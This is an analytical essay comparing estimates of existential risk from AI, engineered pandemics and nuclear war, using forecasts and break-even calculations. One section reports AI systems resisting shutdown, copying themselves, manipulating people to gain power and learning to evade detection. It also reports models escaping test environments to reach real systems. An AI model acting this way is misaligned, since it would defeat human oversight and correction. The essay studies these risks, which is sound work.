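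The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, found little support for Ord's 1 in 30 estimate in the book's chapter on pandemics. He accepts most of Ord's facts about laboratory leaks and weak treaties, but thinks they show a danger of ordinary pandemics. The American government commissioned a thousand-page assessment of gain-of-function research, which had a worst case of 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk. Ord describes the accidents and size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists. But Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even a single battle.

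Thorstad also disputes Ord's best example of a group with the motive, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. He says Ord is wrong that the cult sought to destroy humanity. Even if it did, he adds, that would show only that some people want a catastrophe, and the doubt is about whether biotechnology will let them cause one.

A commenter replied that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the past record as proof of safety, since there could be no direct evidence of that future danger yet. But it also means Ord's 1 in 30 estimate is a forecast about technology nobody has seen, and his argument would support 1 in 100 or 1 in 300 about as well.

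James Fodor's estimate of 0.0002% is lower than Ord's by a factor of about 17,000. Fodor's estimate depends on five conditions: an extinction-level pathogen is possible, technology advances far enough to make it, someone produces and releases it, public health measures fail everywhere, and medicine fails too. If about 7,000 survivors are enough to continue the species, the pandemic has to kill more than 99.9999% of people. Fodor doubted that states would want such a weapon as a deterrent, because proving they had one would help others prepare a defence. He also argued that as biotechnology spreads, it reaches the far larger number of people who work on preventing disease.

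One reply to Fodor was that he had estimated only extinction, while Ord's figure also includes unrecoverable collapse. The person who made this point did not expect it to explain much of the difference, and it doesn't. If half of Ord's risk is extinction, the comparable figure is 1.67%, still more than 8,000 times Fodor's. If only a tenth is, the factor is still about 1,700. A more serious problem for Fodor is that his five conditions may not be independent. An attacker capable of meeting the first three might also choose a pathogen that defeats the usual responses, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent can give too low a figure, even if each is reasonable on its own.

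Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, also arrived at figures far below Ord's, and their models give both P and q. One model covers pandemics caused by research. They started with a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an American laboratory accident causes a global pandemic, doubled it to cover deliberate misuse, and multiplied by four to cover other countries. This gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or roughly 1.6% to 55% over a century. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be existential, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". At the high end of their range, q would have to rise from 0.01% to 18% to match Ord's AI risk. At the low end, even a q of 100% would not be enough.

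Their other model extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks, in which attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. If there is one biological attack a year, the chance of one that kills more than 5 billion people is about 0.14% per century. They assumed that a tenth of such attacks would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a risk of 0.014%. This q of 10% is well within the range that Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 implies in the first table. They and Ord disagree almost entirely about P, because with the same q his estimate would require a P of 33%, about 240 times theirs.

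Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that models built on historical data leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build. They did not present these results as their best guess about the century. Ord's 1 in 30 consists largely of that omitted risk, and the models are useful mainly for showing how little of his figure can come from the historical record. Thorstad thinks that even Millett and Snyder-Beattie's low figures lack credible support.

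Even a somewhat lower pandemic estimate makes AI's place at the top more secure. With the equal split between extinction and collapse, the ceiling is 5.5 times the estimated risk, so if the estimate is below about 1.8% (1 in 55), the ceiling is below 10% and no value of n produces a tie. Thorstad found that leading effective altruists put the existential risk from biology by 2100 between 1% and 3.3%, which places Ord at the top of the range. At 1%, the ceiling is 5.5%.

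This assumes the AI figure stays at 10%. Critics who think Ord's pandemic estimate is too high often think the same of his AI estimate, as both Fodor and Thorstad do. If both figures are ten times too high, the break-even n is still 50%. Doubts about the evidence widen AI's lead only when they apply more strongly to pandemics, as they do in Fodor's estimates.

### AI-enabled epidemics

Since Ord wrote the book, researchers have begun to measure how language models might change P. In his 2024 talk he did not regard their help to attackers as a new kind of risk, but as a faster version of the spread of biotechnology he already feared. (Whether a pandemic that AI made possible should count as an AI risk is a separate question.)

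For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

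The experts also thought precautions would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

A practical trial then gave a less alarming result. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, in some cases with the biological safeguards removed. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues,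 reports that 77 superforecasters and experts had given median predictions of 27% with language models and 12% without. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off.

After hearing the results, forecasters in a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their initial 0.3% matched the baseline in the earlier survey, even though AI had by then passed the test that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different panels and slightly different questions, but the comparison suggests that people give more weight to an AI capability when they imagine it than after it arrives.

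The trial is weaker evidence about newer models. The forecasters expected the success rate with language models to reach only 11% by 2030, but said that a fivefold advantage for the AI group in a repeat of the trial would raise their outbreak estimate to 0.7%. Their estimates also varied widely, with the middle half in the first survey running from 0.005% to 1%. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) points to scientists' recent use of AI to produce novel viruses, and argues for building several layers of defence before the capability matures.

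The modelling report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only lone attackers. It estimates that AI assistance might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by one of them from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates.

The values below extend these yearly figures to a century at a constant rate. This is crude, because most of the forecasts cover only 2028.

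| Forecast | Yearly chance | Chance over a century (P) | q implied by 1 in 30 | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers, no AI assistance | 0.15% | 14% | 24% | 72% |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | 0.2% | 18% | 18% | 55% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, baseline | 0.3% | 26% | 13% | 39% |
| Lone attackers with AI assistance | 1.0% | 63% | 5% | 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 78% | 4% | 13% |

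Over a century, the institute's highest estimate is three times its baseline, which is also the size of the gap between pandemics and AI. If the baseline corresponded to Ord's 1 in 30, and P rose from 26% to 78% while q stayed at 13%, the existential risk from engineered pandemics would reach 10%.

But q would probably not stay the same. An epidemic that just meets the institute's threshold kills about one person in 80,000. By Ord's estimate, Covid killed 250 times that many without threatening humanity's future. For the 1 in 30 estimate to be right at the baseline rate, one in eight of these epidemics would have to be an existential catastrophe, which is very hard to believe of the kind forecasters have in mind for 2028. The report on lone attackers estimates that AI assistance would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. If all of those come from the additional epidemics, each kills about 1.4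 million people on average. More attacks of that size would raise P a great deal but existential risk hardly at all. Engineered pandemics would close the gap with AI only if language models helped with the rare attacks that could end civilization, and none of these forecasts measures that.

### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria, a danger that Ord's 2020 estimates may not have included, came to wide attention in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating them. These bacteria would be synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away. They feared that such bacteria would escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and would have few natural enemies to stop them spreading. They wanted nobody to create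 mirror life unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe.

Mirror bacteria could weaken two of the usual reasons for thinking the world could recover from a pandemic. An ordinary human disease spares crops and livestock, and it tends to die down when it runs out of people to infect. A mirror bacterium that lived in soil and infected plants might damage the food supply and remain a hazard to survivors. The chances of extinction, collapse and non-recovery could then all be higher than for other engineered pathogens.

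The warning about mirror life came without a probability of release or of a release causing permanent catastrophe. Pandemics need another 6.7 percentage points to match AI. If mirror life falls outside Ord's 1 in 30 and any release would cause permanent catastrophe, a 6.7% chance of release by 2120 would close that gap. If only half of releases would do so, the chance would have to be about 13%. Some of this risk may already be included in Ord's separate 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks of human origin.

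## How far the AI permanence factor would have to fall

People might reverse some AI takeovers, just as they might rebuild after some wars and pandemics. The AI permanence factor, f, is the share of AI catastrophes that people could never reverse. The lower f is, the smaller AI's lead over nuclear war and engineered pandemics as an existential risk.

Ord did not estimate this share separately. His 10% is a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century times a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. In his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, he based the 50% on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys in which AI experts and the public both gave about that number. For the 20%, he pointed to the researchers trying to align AI with human values, who find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. These are reasons to expect a loss of control but have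 little bearing on what would happen afterwards. But the 20% already includes permanence, so his figure amounts to a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe with f at or close to 100%.

With P(AI) fixed at 10%, AI's risk is 10% × f, so it equals a rival's risk when f is the rival's risk divided by 10%.

| Rival | Existential risk | Break-even f | Takeovers humanity would have to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
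| Nuclear war, Ord's figure | 0.1% | 1% | 99 in 100 |
| Nuclear war, if no collapsed civilization ever recovers | 0.55% | 5.5% | about 95 in 100 |
| Engineered pandemics, Ord's figure | 3.3% | 33% | 67 in 100 |
| Nuclear war, if every full-scale war is terminal | 5% | 50% | 50 in 100 |

A permanence factor of 1% is not a serious possibility, because it would be odd to call AI takeovers by that name if people undid 99 of every 100. The 50% threshold looks easier to reach, but only because it is based on the worst outcome for every nuclear war. The 33% threshold for pandemics is the only one that might fall within the range of ordinary disagreement, since someone could reasonably believe that humanity would recover from two in three AI catastrophes.

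For pandemics to rival AI, f would still have to fall to a third of its starting value even if Ord's figure already allows for some reversals. If he had f at 80% in mind, P(AI) would be 12.5%, and the break-even f would be 27%.

### When f and n both move

So far only AI's risk has changed. A critic of Ord's ranking could also think him too optimistic about rebuilding after a pandemic. If extinction and unrecovered collapse contribute equally to his pandemic figure, the two risks are equal when

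1.67% + 16.7% × n = 10% × f

and solving for n gives

n* = 0.6f − 0.1

| AI permanence factor (f) | AI's risk | Break-even non-recovery probability (n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 70% | 7% | 32% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 33% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 17% | 1.7% | 0% |

Each 10-percentage-point drop in f lowers the threshold for n by 6 percentage points. Once f is below about 17%, engineered pandemics pose a greater existential risk than AI even if every collapsed civilization recovers, because the chance that a pandemic kills everyone is then larger than the total existential risk from AI.

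The row for 50% shows that two modest changes can together make the AI and pandemic risks equal, though neither is enough alone. With f at 100% and n at Ord's 10%, AI's risk is 10%, three times the pandemic risk of 3.3%. Halving f to 50% lowers AI's risk to 5%, which is still 1.5 times the pandemic risk. Doubling n to 20% raises the pandemic risk by a factor of 1.5, to 5%, which closes the remaining gap. The risks are also equal with f at 58% and n at 25%, where AI's risk falls and the pandemic risk rises by the same factor of about 1.7.

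Combining a lower f with a higher n is awkward, though, because the first reflects optimism about humanity's ability to recover and the second reflects pessimism. Someone generally optimistic would lower both. With f at 50% and n at 1%, AI's risk is 5% against 1.8% for pandemics, so AI's lead is almost unchanged. Someone generally pessimistic would leave f at 100% and would need n at 50% to break even.

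One can consistently hold that f is low and n is high. People living under an AI takeover might still have factories, universities and one another, while the survivors of a collapse would have lost most of that. Taking back a working civilization would then be easier than rebuilding a ruined one. Whether that is plausible depends on how hard the AI systems would fight to keep control.

Changing both f and n narrows the gap with AI much less for nuclear war than for engineered pandemics. With the values reconstructed from Ord's comments, the equation is n* = 20f − 0.1, so a tie is possible only if f is 5.5% or lower. If half of all collapses were permanent, f would still have to fall to 3%.

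### Carlsmith's six steps

The most useful published check on f is the chain of estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), because it continues past the first disaster. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The running products are this report's calculations.

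| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
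| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In this chain, f, the share of AI catastrophes that are existential, depends on which step counts as the catastrophe. If it is the trillion dollars of damage, P(AI) is 13.5% and f is 38%. If it is the disempowerment of humanity, P(AI) is 5.4% and f is 95%. The existential risk is 5.1% either way. A critic who lowers f by counting smaller disasters therefore also has to raise P(AI), and may arrive at the same risk as Ord.

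Carlsmith's fifth step covers both how far the damage spreads and whether it lasts. In explaining the 40%, he stresses the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human power. Much of the other 60% therefore seems to cover failures that never reach the whole world. If all of it instead covered worldwide takeovers that people later reverse, 40% of worldwide takeovers would be permanent, the lowest share consistent with his numbers. Multiplying this by the 95% gives 38%, which, applied to Ord's 10%, would put AI at 3.8%, just above pandemics at 3.3%. Carlsmith's numbers could therefore shrink AI's lead almost to nothing, but they would not reverse it unless n also rose.

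The 95% is a separate estimate of how likely it is that permanent rule by AI would be bad. Carlsmith leaves a small chance that it would not be, for instance because the systems turned out to pursue a good future. A more hopeful reader can treat this as another multiplier on AI's risk. Bringing 10% down to 3.3% without changing f would require a 67% chance that humanity's permanent loss of power does no great harm to the future.

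In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total estimate to more than 10% without giving new probabilities for the six steps. If the whole increase came from the fifth step, its probability would have to be at least 78%. If it came entirely from the first four, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure would have to rise to at least 26%, and f would stay at 38%. The revision is therefore evidence that AI risk is higher, but not that f is higher.

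He also tested low and high values for each step and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. That range is wider than any plausible disagreement about f would produce.

### Whether people could take back control

The main argument for a high f is that AI systems would resist correction. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable system with its own aims would have reasons to stop people from shutting it down or changing it. It might copy itself onto an unknown number of computers, keep backups and survive in conditions that would kill people. Deterrence might also fail against an opponent with no territory to strike back at.

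Ord described to Wiblin and colleagues how such a system could gain power without robots. It would spread to millions of poorly secured computers, get people to act for it by paying, threatening or tempting them, and build a criminal network until it was as strong as a state. By that stage, he thought, it would be "almost impossible to eradicate". He compared this rise to power with those of Hitler and Stalin, who each began as one person and came to control a large share of the world's military power, mostly by manipulating others.

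If an AI took over the whole world, there would also be nobody outside its control to help, as there can be when a single country is occupied. Even if the survivors of a plague have lost far more, they can fail to rebuild for a thousand years and then succeed, because nobody is working against them. People trying to overthrow an AI might face an opponent that learned from each attempt.

Turning the machines off may not be enough either. In their conceptual study *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that an off switch works well for a known system on known hardware, but less well when many copies are running in different countries, when hospitals and power grids depend on the system, or when nobody notices the danger until others have acted on the system's outputs. An organisation could then have the legal right to shut the system down but be unable to accept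 the consequences.

The case for a lower f starts from the limits of AI systems. Carlsmith stresses the difference between an AI that is "better than human" and one that is "arbitrarily capable". A system seeking power would need computers, money, factories and often human labour. It would face governments, companies and other AI systems, including some still under human control and some with rival aims. Because the world's infrastructure is built for people, an AI that seized power through hacking alone might still need human workers to keep its electricity on, which would give those workers some leverage.

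As a last resort, people could shut down the internet or destroy every computer. That might end a takeover, but it could also cause a civilization that depends on computers to collapse. If there were survivors, the chance that the collapse was permanent would depend on n. Lowering f this way would therefore reduce existential risk by less than the drop in f suggests.

Some takeovers might stop partway. Carlsmith considers cases in which people can't remove a misaligned system, or won't make the sacrifices needed to remove it, and so share power with it or confine it to one domain. He thinks this situation would already be dire, and doubts that it would be stable, since a system with long-range goals would keep seeking more power. Other systems that had behaved well until then might also turn against people once the first had weakened human institutions. Both possibilities make an early failure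 harder to reverse than it first appears.

Warning incidents are a better reason for hope. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Carlsmith had expected something like this, and thought frightening failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. He noted that people have held back from human cloning and, after several accidents, from much nuclear power.

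He also gave reasons not to rely on it. Training may teach a system to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well, and more capable systems will be better at judging which misbehaviour people can detect, so the warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Some developers may also continue despite the warnings. Global warming is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about warming by the 1980s. The response to AI in 2026 was also mixed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and in late August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

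Even a very good response to such incidents would mostly lower P(AI), not f. People contained these systems while humans still held nearly all the power, so the incidents are evidence about whether humanity can prevent a takeover, but little evidence about whether it could undo one. Many arguments for a low f are likewise arguments that AI catastrophes are unlikely. They are a good reason to doubt Ord's 10%, but they should not be counted again as a reason to expect recovery.

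Good arguments that humans would survive can be just as misleading, because they do little to show that humanity would not permanently lose most of its potential. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, lists several reasons that participants gave for doubting that AI would kill everyone. Hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain, and it might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Ord himself doubts that an AI would want everyone dead, because humans may be the most interesting thing it could study. But scattered survivors would not restore human control, and a humanity left alone on Earth while machines took everything else would still have lost most of its potential.

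If "AI catastrophe" means a worldwide loss of control, f seems more likely to be well above 33% than below it. The evidence for this is all argument, because nobody has ever tried to recover from such a loss of control.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Whether an AI catastrophe is permanent depends on how it ends. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be alive and even prosperous but can no longer influence civilization's direction. They do not estimate how likely any of these is. Extinction is always permanent. Recovery from a collapse requires the survivors to rebuild, and recovery from disempowerment requires a realistic way for people to regain their influence.

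An invented example shows what this does to f. Suppose 30% of AI catastrophes kill everyone, 20% destroy civilization and 50% leave people alive under AI control. If one collapse in ten is permanent, and half of the cases of AI control are, then

f = 30% + 20% × 10% + 50% × 50% = 57%

To bring f down to the 33% at which AI equals pandemics, only about 3% of the cases of AI control could be permanent. If more than a third of AI catastrophes caused extinction, f could not fall to 33% at all, however easily people regained control in the others. (In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI was between about a sixth and a quarter of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

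Sienicki and Sienicki also use a formula close to P × f. They multiply the chance of an AI catastrophe by the chance that it leads to at least one of the three permanent outcomes, then add the chance of reaching such an outcome without a catastrophe. The added term covers a gradual process in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back, even though each step might be sensible.

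It is unclear whether Ord's 10% includes this slow route. If it does, and the route accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points, only the other 8 are multiplied by f. AI risk then equals pandemic risk when 2% + 8% × f = 3.3%, which puts the break-even f at 17% instead of 33%. No value of f would bring AI risk down to Ord's nuclear figure, because the slow route alone is 20 times as large.

Their paper is less helpful to anyone confident that f is close to 100%. They point out that a failure to recover by a certain date does not show that recovery is impossible, and that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence. Most arguments for a high f show that an AI would be very hard to remove, not that it would rule forever. The same standard applies to n, so it favours neither side of the comparison.

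They also warn against reading too much into a conditional probability. Better safeguards might mainly prevent the milder catastrophes, which people could have reversed anyway. For example, P(AI) might fall from 20% to 10% while f rose from 50% to 80%. The risk would drop from 10% to 8%, even though a catastrophe would be more likely to be permanent if it occurred.

### Higher estimates of AI risk

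Ord has not replaced his 10%, but at least one prominent estimate from 2026 is much more alarming. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, gave no number but wrote that more senior employees are more worried. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

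Hubinger's estimate for AI is close to Ord's, but it covers a decade rather than a century and counts only extinction. Lowering f does not reduce this estimate, because extinction is permanent. If Ord's pandemic risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 0.3% per decade, roughly a thirtieth of Hubinger's figure. Even if no civilization ever recovered from a pandemic, the risk would be about 2% per decade. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate therefore has to rank AI first for the coming decade, unless they think pandemics are far more dangerous than Ord does.

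It is still one person's estimate, and people who choose to work on AI safety are more worried about AI than most. Carlsmith admitted the same about himself and his friends. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts is broader but older. As Nolan describes it, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. A narrower event should not be more likely than a broader one, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the answer.

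Forecasts of AI risk also rise when forecasters assume that advanced AI will arrive. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters, and from 2% to 6% among experts, when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Ord's estimate also depends on the chance that such AI arrives. In 2026 he gave 2038 as his median date for AI able to take over the world, which is hard to reconcile with only a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century. If that 50% became 90% and the 20% risk given such AI stayed the same, his AI figure would be 18%. He has not published that number, and he may also have changed his mind about the 20%.

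The next table shows what a different AI figure does to the thresholds, with Ord's estimates for the rivals unchanged.

| AI's risk at f = 100% | Break-even f, pandemics | Break-even f, nuclear war | Break-even n for pandemics, if f stays at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 33% | 1% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.5% | 110% (impossible) |
| 40% | 8% | 0.25% | 230% (impossible) |

If the AI estimate is above 18.3%, pessimism about recovery from pandemics can no longer change the order unless f also falls. At an estimate of 20%, the joint formula becomes n* = 1.2f − 0.1. Halving f then only offsets the doubling of the AI estimate from Ord's 10%, which returns n* to 50%. Lowering n* to 20% would require an f of 25%, compared with 50% on Ord's figure.

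Many estimates are lower, and these have the opposite effect. Aird records figures for AI from 0.05% to 50%, though they do not all measure the same thing. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that new evidence could most change large estimates for very uncertain risks, since each is an average over a wide range of possibilities. If better evidence lowered his AI figure to 2%, engineered pandemics would rank first with f at 100% and n still at 10%.

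## Break-even values in forecasts of both catastrophe and extinction

The thresholds so far rest mostly on Ord's estimates, and he never split his pandemic figure into its two factors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants forecast the probabilities of both catastrophe and human extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives the chance of extinction if a catastrophe happens. This is d in the earlier formulas, the part of q that doesn't depend on recovery.

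The tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. A catastrophe meant the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. Deaths in a nuclear winter counted towards the nuclear total.

Clancy (2024) describes the four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of discussion. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more.

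Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists stayed more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, after four months of discussion that changed few minds. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, the organisers rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting other participants' answers.

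### Superforecasters: nuclear war leads on catastrophe, AI on extinction

The first two columns of figures below are the superforecasters' medians. The other two come from dividing those medians, and the forecasters did not give them.

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction | Break-even value against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | |
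| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 47.5% |

A nuclear catastrophe is almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI is five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. AI is the greater extinction risk only because an AI catastrophe is more likely to lead to extinction. If nuclear catastrophes led to extinction as often as AI catastrophes do, the nuclear extinction risk would be 0.71%, nearly double AI's.

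For the two extinction risks to be equal, the probability of extinction given a nuclear catastrophe would have to rise from 1.9% to 9.5%, or the probability given an AI catastrophe would have to fall from 18% to 3.5%. Both values are possible. Ord's figures gave an impossible nuclear threshold of 200% because he estimated a lower chance of nuclear war than of existential catastrophe from AI. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at ten times the chance of extinction from AI, so their ranking depends on how likely a nuclear catastrophe is to lead to extinction.

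AI's risk is 5 times the nuclear risk in the superforecasters' medians and 100 times in Ord's table, so Hadshar is wrong to write that they agree on this ratio. Ord also ranks pathogens well above nuclear war, while the superforecasters rank them below it. To match AI, engineered pathogens would need a conditional probability of extinction 38 times as high as the superforecasters' numbers imply.

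Participants gave geographical reasons for the low conditional probability for nuclear war. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody is likely to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. They agreed much less about nuclear winter. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would.

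### What unrecovered collapse would add

Because q also includes permanent collapses of civilization, nuclear war could match AI's 0.38% without a higher risk of extinction. It would do so if 7.7% of nuclear catastrophes led to permanent collapse, in addition to the 1.9% that kill nearly everyone. The chance of non-recovery needed to reach 7.7% depends on c, the share of nuclear catastrophes that destroy civilization everywhere but leave survivors.

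| Share of nuclear catastrophes that end in collapse (c) | Break-even non-recovery probability (n*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 153% (impossible) |
| 10% | 77% |
| 18.5% | 41% |
| 50% | 15% |

The third row uses Ord's assumption that collapse is about ten times as likely as extinction. If one in ten collapses is permanent, as he also assumed, the nuclear risk doubles to 0.15% and the AI risk is still 2.6 times as large. The last row would require civilization to be very fragile, because a nuclear catastrophe, as the tournament defines it, can leave almost nine-tenths of humanity alive.

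All these values count permanent collapse after a nuclear war but only extinction after an AI catastrophe, which understates AI's risk relative to nuclear war's. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 82% of AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 survivors, and some of them might live under AI systems they could never remove. The next table adds these cases to AI's risk.

| Share of AI catastrophes with survivors that are permanent | AI's risk | Break-even q for nuclear war | Unrecovered collapses needed, as a share of nuclear catastrophes |
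|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.56% | 14% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.26% | 31% | 30% |
| 100% | 2.13% | 53% | 51% |

Even the last row may understate AI's risk, because an AI takeover that killed fewer than one person in ten would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament, however long it lasted. If the total probability of permanent AI outcomes short of extinction were more than about 3.6%, AI's risk would exceed 4% and nuclear war could not match it at any value of q.

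The superforecasters gave no forecast for such outcomes. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a small follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. That is a long period, and some of these harms, such as a century of low well-being, would not be permanent. Still, the sceptics doubted that AI would kill everyone soon but saw a substantial chance of serious harm, so counting only extinction probably leaves out a large part of AI's risk.

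### The experts' higher thresholds

The experts' medians put AI first on both measures. Each row uses specialists in that hazard.

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction | Break-even value against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 3% | 25% | |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 37.5% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 33% | 100% |

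The experts' probability of extinction from AI is 5.5 times their probability of extinction from nuclear war. That ratio is close to the superforecasters' 5.1, but the experts' break-even threshold for nuclear war is four times as high. This is because their probability of a nuclear catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', while their probability of extinction from AI is eight times as high. For nuclear war to match AI, 31% of nuclear catastrophes would have to end in unrecovered collapse. The two risks would also be equal if the probability of extinction given an AI catastrophe fell from 25% to 4.6%.

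The pathogen specialists gave a catastrophic engineered pandemic a higher chance of leading to extinction than the AI specialists gave an AI catastrophe. But they put the chance of such a pandemic at only 3%, which leaves the overall extinction risk from engineered pathogens at a third of the risk from AI, the same ratio as in Ord's table. To match AI, the probability of extinction given a catastrophic pandemic would have to triple from 33% to 100%, meaning that every engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have to cause extinction.

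These comparisons rest on forecasts from only about 30 AI specialists, 13 nuclear specialists and 7 biological risk specialists. They also compare one group's view of AI with another group's view of war, and specialists may take their own subject more seriously. Several groups answered the nuclear question, which allows a partial check on whether they do.

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 | Implied conditional |
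|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| General existential-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Public survey | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The highest catastrophe forecast is only two and a half times the lowest, while the conditional probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of ten. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that superforecasters and nuclear specialists disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a conflict. The general existential-risk experts' conditional probability of 9.7% is just above the 9.5% at which nuclear war matches the superforecasters' AI figure. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' other forecasts could therefore rank nuclear war above AI by adopting the general experts' 9.7%, though that would be a selective choice. The same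 9.7% is far too low for nuclear war to match the AI specialists' 3%.

### Why the pathogen figures are weaker

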